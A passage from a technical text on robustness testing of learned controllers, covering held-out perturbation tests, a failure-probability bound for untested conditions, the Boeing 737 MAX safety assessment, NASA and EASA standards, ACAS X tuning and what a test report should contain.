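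The randomised policies were already slow in the nominal test, so the springs don't explain all of their poor result. Measured by lost speed alone, they were the least sensitive, losing 0.42 m/s compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for the other methods, but a policy that starts slow has less speed to lose. Cha and colleagues also report a root-mean-square speed error of only 0.20 m/s for domain randomisation in another nominal test at 0.8 m/s. The average speed of 0.42 m/s in the first nominal test would imply an error of at least 0.38 m/s at that target, so the two tests must have differed in some way.

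The springs also resemble the training perturbations of the winning method. Its random networks produce no torque when their input is zero, and a spring produces none at the joint's initial position. A spring reaches 50 Nm, the training maximum, when the joint has turned 0.2 radians (about 11°). The policy may therefore have been trained on spring-like torques, even though the springs themselves were new to it. The researchers did not report a policy trained with the springs in its model, so it is unknown how much of the lost speed another policy could recover.

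Tests with soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet gave the same ranking. In 60-second tests, all three randomised policies fell within 6 seconds, two of the three policies trained with random forces fell later, and all three trained with state-dependent torques stayed up.

On the real robot, policies from all three methods walked across the laboratory floor. The researchers then fitted different feet and extra batteries and had the robot walk on a soft gym mat. The randomised policies fell with every training seed, while those trained with state-dependent torques all crossed the mat. If each of three seeds was tested in one independent crossing, three successes rule out only failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence.

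Cha and colleagues also compared three widths of randomisation. The forward-speed error was 0.345 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.201 m/s with the ranges they adopted and 0.265 m/s with wide ones. Ranges that are too narrow can therefore increase the error more than ranges that are too wide. The 0.201 m/s figure is probably slightly optimistic, because the researchers used this comparison to choose the ranges.

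### Testing the repaired policy on new perturbations

A repaired policy will usually pass the test that prompted the repair, because the engineers changed it until it did. It may have become more robust in general, or it may only cope with the perturbations in that test. To find out which, the tester needs perturbations that nobody used to train the policy, tune it or choose between versions.

Suppose a test consists of 50 fixed perturbations, drawn at random from the plausible range, and every version of a policy fails on 5% of that range. If the engineers try ten independent versions, there is a 55% chance that at least one passes all 50, but that version would have only a 7.7% chance of passing 50 new perturbations. Real repairs overfit faster, because the engineers aim each change at the cases that failed. This is the simulation optimisation bias described by Muratore and colleagues,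 except that the engineers do part of the optimising.

An experiment by Mankowitz and colleagues shows how easily a held-out test can stop being independent of training. They trained a policy to swing up pendulums 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m long, then tested it at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 m. Performance improved when they moved the third training length closer to the test lengths. This result is useful for choosing training models. But if engineers adjusted the training length until the test score was good enough, they would have tuned the policy to the test and would need other lengths to judge it.

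The tester should therefore reserve perturbations for the final test before repairs begin. Some should use new random values from the training ranges, to test whether the policy works between the values it trained on. Others should use values slightly outside those ranges, to measure how quickly performance declines there. At least one should change a mechanism that training never varied, as the joint springs did. The tester should also repeat the nominal test and every earlier failure, because a repair can worsen performance that was previously acceptable.

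If the policy fails the final test and the engineers use the result to repair it, the perturbations in that test become part of the development set. The engineers can easily draw new parameter values for another test, but new mechanisms and hardware conditions are much scarcer, so it makes sense to save some until they expect to make no more changes.

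## What a passed test justifies about deployment

Suppose a policy stays within its limit throughout a well-planned perturbation test. To conclude that it will also perform acceptably in service, engineers need four premises:

1. Relevance: the performance metric captures what matters in service.
2. Coverage: the real system lies within the tested set, so some combination of parameters makes the evaluation model behave as the real system does.
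3. Performance: the policy performs acceptably across that set.
4. Persistence: the first three premises stay true while the system is in use.

A perturbation test supports only the performance premise. If the tester sampled the set at random, the test supports that premise only up to a stated failure rate.

To judge whether the metric is relevant, the tester can consult accident records and the people who will operate the machine, collect the failures those people consider serious, and check that each one would change the metric. For example, success rate alone would not have revealed most of the problems with the catamaran policy trained without the rate limiter.

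Measurements of the real system and matched field experiments are needed to show that the test covered the conditions the controller will face. Whether the result still applies later has to be checked through maintenance records, monitoring and control over changes, because a firmware update can add a rate limit to a motor that had none, and updating the policy creates a new one that nobody has tested.

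### The chance of being outside the tested set

Let "inside" mean that the real system lies within the tested set, and "outside" that it doesn't. Then

P(failure) = P(failure | inside) P(inside) + P(failure | outside) P(outside)

Neither P(inside) nor P(failure | outside) can exceed 1, so

P(failure) ≤ P(failure | inside) + P(outside)

Suppose the failure probability is 0.1% inside the set, and there is a 5% chance that the real system lies outside it. The bound is then 5.1%. Lowering the failure probability inside the set to 0.01% would reduce the bound only to 5.01%, and demonstrating that would take about 30,000 successful runs in a row instead of 3,000. Even a proof that the policy never fails inside the set would leave a bound of 5%. Reducing the chance that the system lies outside the set from 5% to 1% would lower the bound to 1.1% with no extra runs.

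The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the policy always fails outside the set. If the policy failed in only a tenth of those cases, the total would be about 0.6%. But the tester can justify that lower failure rate only by testing the policy in those conditions, which would then be part of the tested set.

The 5% can describe two situations. Suppose a company flies 1,000 drones of the same design, each carrying one parcel. If 5% of parcels are heavier than any in the test, about 50 drones are outside the set. If the engineers are instead 95% sure of an aerodynamic model that all the drones share, the drones are either all inside the set or all outside it. The bound for a single drone is 5.1% in both situations, but in the second there is a 5% chance that the whole fleet is at risk.

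### Can anyone estimate that chance?

Nobody can know P(outside). Measurements can show how often a known parameter leaves its range, but not how likely it is that the model omits a mechanism nobody has thought of, so any figure for that is a judgement. Dropping the term still amounts to setting it to zero, which is the least plausible estimate. Engineers can also reduce P(outside), or the resulting harm, without knowing its exact size.

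One way is to test a more conservative set. Suppose the original range covers 95% of real systems and a wider range covers another 4%. If the policy fails in 10% of runs in the added part, the bound becomes

0.95 × 0.1% + 4% × 10% + 1% ≈ 1.5%

Testing the policy over the wider range has cut the bound by more than two thirds, though the policy may not be acceptable there. But widening the range of parameter values doesn't help when the model leaves out a mechanism.

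Field data can support the estimate. If engineers log the relevant parameters on 299 representative, independent flights and every value lies inside the tested ranges, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of flights fall outside. The logs cover only what the sensors measure, so to look for mechanisms missing from the evaluation model, the engineers can use it to predict the machine's motion one second ahead and compare the predictions with the recordings. If no tested parameter values reproduce the recorded motion, the machine is probably outside the tested set, though the comparison may not show why.

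Staged deployment starts with a few machines in mild conditions and expands only if they perform well. It measures the overall failure rate directly, without estimating the two terms separately. If the model has an error that affects every drone, a first stage of 20 drones also puts far fewer at risk than a launch of 1,000. But demonstrating a very low failure rate would take too many flights, and success in mild conditions is weak evidence about harsh ones.

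A monitor can check during operation whether the system is still within the tested set. If it isn't, the monitor hands control to a fallback, such as a simpler controller or a human pilot. Suppose the monitor notices 90% of departures in time, and the fallback then fails in 5% of cases. The bound falls to

0.1% + 5% × 10% + 5% × 90% × 5% ≈ 0.8%

The 90% and the 5% each need their own evidence. Some warnings come too late, as the Gripen's did. The fallback must also work outside the tested set, because that is where it takes over. If the fallback is a person, the argument depends on assumptions about how people respond.

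### The Boeing 737 MAX

Such assumptions proved wrong in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined those assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted when the reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

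Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser to its full authority when it should not. For normal flight, it classified this hazard as "major", a level below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification relied on pilots responding in time, and Boeing's assumptions included these four:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
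- Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, by re-trimming the aircraft or changing its configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews would follow the memorised procedures for the failure.

Boeing's assumptions were the same for all its models and were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

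Boeing then had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator that moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the extra force on the control column. Boeing did not simulate the faults that could trigger MCAS, such as a false angle-of-attack reading, so the pilots never faced the other warnings such a fault would cause.

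In service, false readings triggered MCAS on three flights. They also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. On the first flight, a Lion Air crew countered several MCAS movements of the stabiliser before the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect its electric trim. When he reconnected it, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again and the crew completed the flight with manual trim.

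A different crew took off in the same aircraft on 29 October 2018. The stabiliser pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the cutout switches after the second automatic nose-down movement, and the flight data suggest that they then used them to disconnect the electric trim. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently reconnected, and another automatic movement pushed the nose down. All 157 people on board died.

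The pilots responded differently on the three flights, and the NTSB found that their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. These findings were preliminary and concerned the safety assessment, not the full causes of the crashes. The NTSB said when it announced them that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions.

Of the four premises, coverage failed. More sessions in the same simulator would have shown more precisely how pilots respond to a moving stabiliser in an otherwise normal cockpit, but the real cockpits were not otherwise normal. Varying the pilots' reaction time would not have fixed this either, because a crew that counters each movement but leaves the electric trim connected is acting differently from the crew Boeing assumed, not just more slowly. Boeing could have fed a false sensor reading into the simulator and let it produce all its consequences, just as a tester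 can vary a drone's parcel instead of only its mass.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other makers of transport aircraft to revisit every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unwanted control movement. It wanted them to consider how all the possible alerts would affect the pilots, and to change designs, procedures or training where needed. It also recommended that the FAA notify foreign regulators, develop robust methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and build those methods into its certification rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set design standards for systems that help pilots find the most urgent problem among many alerts, and to require aircraft to have them.

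### NASA's standard for simulation results

An organisation can make engineers disclose how well they have supported each premise. NASA's current *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) does this by having them rate a set of factors from 0 to 4. One factor, results robustness, describes how thoroughly the engineers know the sensitivities of their results.

| Level | Sensitivity to single parameters | Sensitivity to combinations |
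|---|---|---|
| 4 | Measured for most, including most or all of the most influential | Measured for many |
| 3 | Measured for many, including many of the most influential | Measured for some |
| 2 | Measured for a few, including few or none of the most influential | Unknown |
| 1 | Estimated from similar problems | – |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | – |

As a guideline, "a few" means less than 20% of the parameters, "many" means 20% to 50%, and "most" means more than half. A tester can claim a level only if they meet all of its conditions, so a tester who swept all the parameters one at a time but tried no combinations could not claim level 3.

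The "robustness" rating here describes the quality of the investigation, not how robust the policy is. A policy whose collision probability rises a hundredfold after a slight change in the model could still receive level 4 if the engineers had measured that sensitivity thoroughly. To judge the policy, a reader also needs the measured sensitivities and the acceptable limit.

NASA requires engineers to determine and report the levels, but it sets no minimum and encourages each programme to choose its own thresholds. Two of the other factors relate to coverage. One is whether the proposed use lies within the conditions under which engineers have validated the model, and the other is where the input data came from.

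If engineers use a model outside its validated conditions or permitted uses, they must attach a warning to the results. It must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results. This is a practical response to the objection about P(outside), because engineers can describe a known departure without assigning it a probability. It doesn't help with departures that nobody has noticed. NASA (2026) has since produced a handbook on meeting this edition's requirements.

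### European guidance on learned components

Aviation regulators are still working out what evidence they need for a learned component, such as a neural-network controller. The most recent documents from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are proposals. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal is planned for 2026.

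In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI (EASA, 2026), with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, which is used to train many of the learned policies in robotics. It also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation.

EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. Developers must provide evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the conditions in which they intend it to work. Robustness testing is one part of this evidence. They must also show that their data represent the domain, and must link their results to the aircraft's safety assessment. The amount of evidence should match the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the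 system.

Much of this corresponds to the four premises. An authority can compare the declared domain with the tested set. For persistence, the agency suggests asking how the operator will detect degraded performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and asking this would have exposed the weakness in the 737 MAX assessment.

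Developers still have to derive a test plan from a declared domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper, criticises the framework for giving limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a whole system's operation into evidence about its learned component. If a drone's domain includes "moderate rain", for example, its engineers have to work out how rain changes the camera images and the thrust, then choose ranges to test for both. Two developers could therefore declare the same domain and test very different ranges.

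### How the ACAS X programme combined its evidence

The 2002 collision of two TCAS-equipped aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, gave the developers of ACAS X, the optimised successor to TCAS, a clear example of a false assumption about pilots. TCAS told one crew to climb, but the pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by recognising that one pilot was not complying and telling the other aircraft to climb. Engineers later modified TCAS for this situation, whereas ACAS X uses a probabilistic model of pilots and aircraft from the start.

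*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes 15 months of tuning that produced nine versions of the ACAS X logic. For each version, the team set penalties for near mid-air collisions, alerts and changes of advice, and a computer calculated the lookup table with the lowest expected penalty. The team then tested the table in simulation, compared it with the existing system (TCAS) and adjusted the penalties to correct any weaknesses. ACAS X had to equal or beat TCAS on every metric.

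The team used different evidence for each metric. They assessed safety by simulating millions of encounters from a model built on nine months of US radar data, with a European model as a further check. They assessed disruption to normal traffic by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had been active, recorded around busy airports in 21 areas. They assessed acceptability to pilots by examining individual encounters and flying the logic in a flight-deck simulator.

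The nine early versions show why relevance needs its own evidence. All were substantially safer than TCAS, and the first three also issued fewer alerts overall. But those three told pilots to climb or descend more often than TCAS did, which disrupts traffic more than telling them to level off or limit their current vertical speed. The developers therefore raised the general penalty for alerts and added one that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. They would probably not have made these changes if they had looked only at collisions and total alerts.

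The ninth version had a risk ratio of 1.48%, which is 59% lower than the 3.60% for TCAS. It also caused half as many near collisions and issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts. Holland and colleagues report a 50% reduction in alerts overall in their results but 59% in their abstract, so the lower figure is safer to use.

These results depend on standard models of sensor noise and pilot response. Both systems used the same models, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how either system would perform with less compliant pilots. The team also used the same recorded encounters to find weaknesses and to measure the improvement, so the alert results are probably slightly optimistic. With more than 100,000 encounters, overfitting to chance events is a small risk, and airports or procedures missing from the recordings are a larger one.

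The tuning was meant to produce logic for a proof-of-concept flight test scheduled for August 2013. A flight test can check assumptions built into a simulation, such as that real transponders supply the data the logic needs and that advisories reach the pilots in time. It cannot realistically confirm the risk ratio, because demonstrating a ratio of at most 1.48% with 95% confidence would take 201 encounters without a near collision, each arranged so that the aircraft would nearly collide without the system. The simulations therefore had to supply the performance evidence, while the flights could test part of the coverage premise.

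A recent update to TCAS took nearly six years, even though it made only a few changes. With ACAS X, engineers can respond much faster when traffic or procedures change, because they can calculate a new table in about 10 minutes and load it without changing the code. They still have to repeat the tests for each new table.

### What a report should state

People who did not run the test can judge the four premises only if the report contains enough detail. The table gives an example for an imaginary collision-avoidance system.

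| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Advisory table 3.2, with its filters and software settings, frozen before the test |
| Metric and threshold | Collision probability per encounter. A parameter set passes if the upper end of its 95% interval is below 0.1%. The team fixed this rule before the first run. |
| Ranges and their sources | Acceleration limit of 0.6 to 1.4 m/s², from flights with 40 aircraft. Pilot delay of 1.6 to 8.4 s, from 79 recorded responses. |
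| Joint variations | The team drew both parameters independently and at random, because it found no link between them. |
| Run counts | 299 parameter sets with 20,000 rollouts each |
| Failures found | Two sets failed, both with an acceleration limit below 0.65 m/s² and a delay above 8 s. |
| Assumptions left untested | The altimeter has no error, and the intruder never turns. |

A result applies only to the version of the policy that the team tested. If the engineers repair the policy after the two failures, the report should give the results for both versions. If they instead ban the system from aircraft with acceleration limits below 0.7 m/s², the report should state the ban, the original range and the new one. Otherwise, readers could not tell a real operating restriction from a range that someone narrowed to get a pass.

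The report should give both the number of parameter sets tested and the number of rollouts per set. A total of about six million rollouts could mean 299 sets with 20,000 rollouts each or three sets with two million each, and three sets reveal very little about the parameter range. The report should also say whether the team drew the sets at random or found them by a directed search.

For each untested assumption, the report should give the reason for leaving it out and the likely direction of its effect. In the example, altimeter errors would probably raise the collision probability, so the reported figures are likely to be too low. The operator can also use these entries to decide what to monitor, such as altimeter errors and the number of encounters in which the intruder turns.
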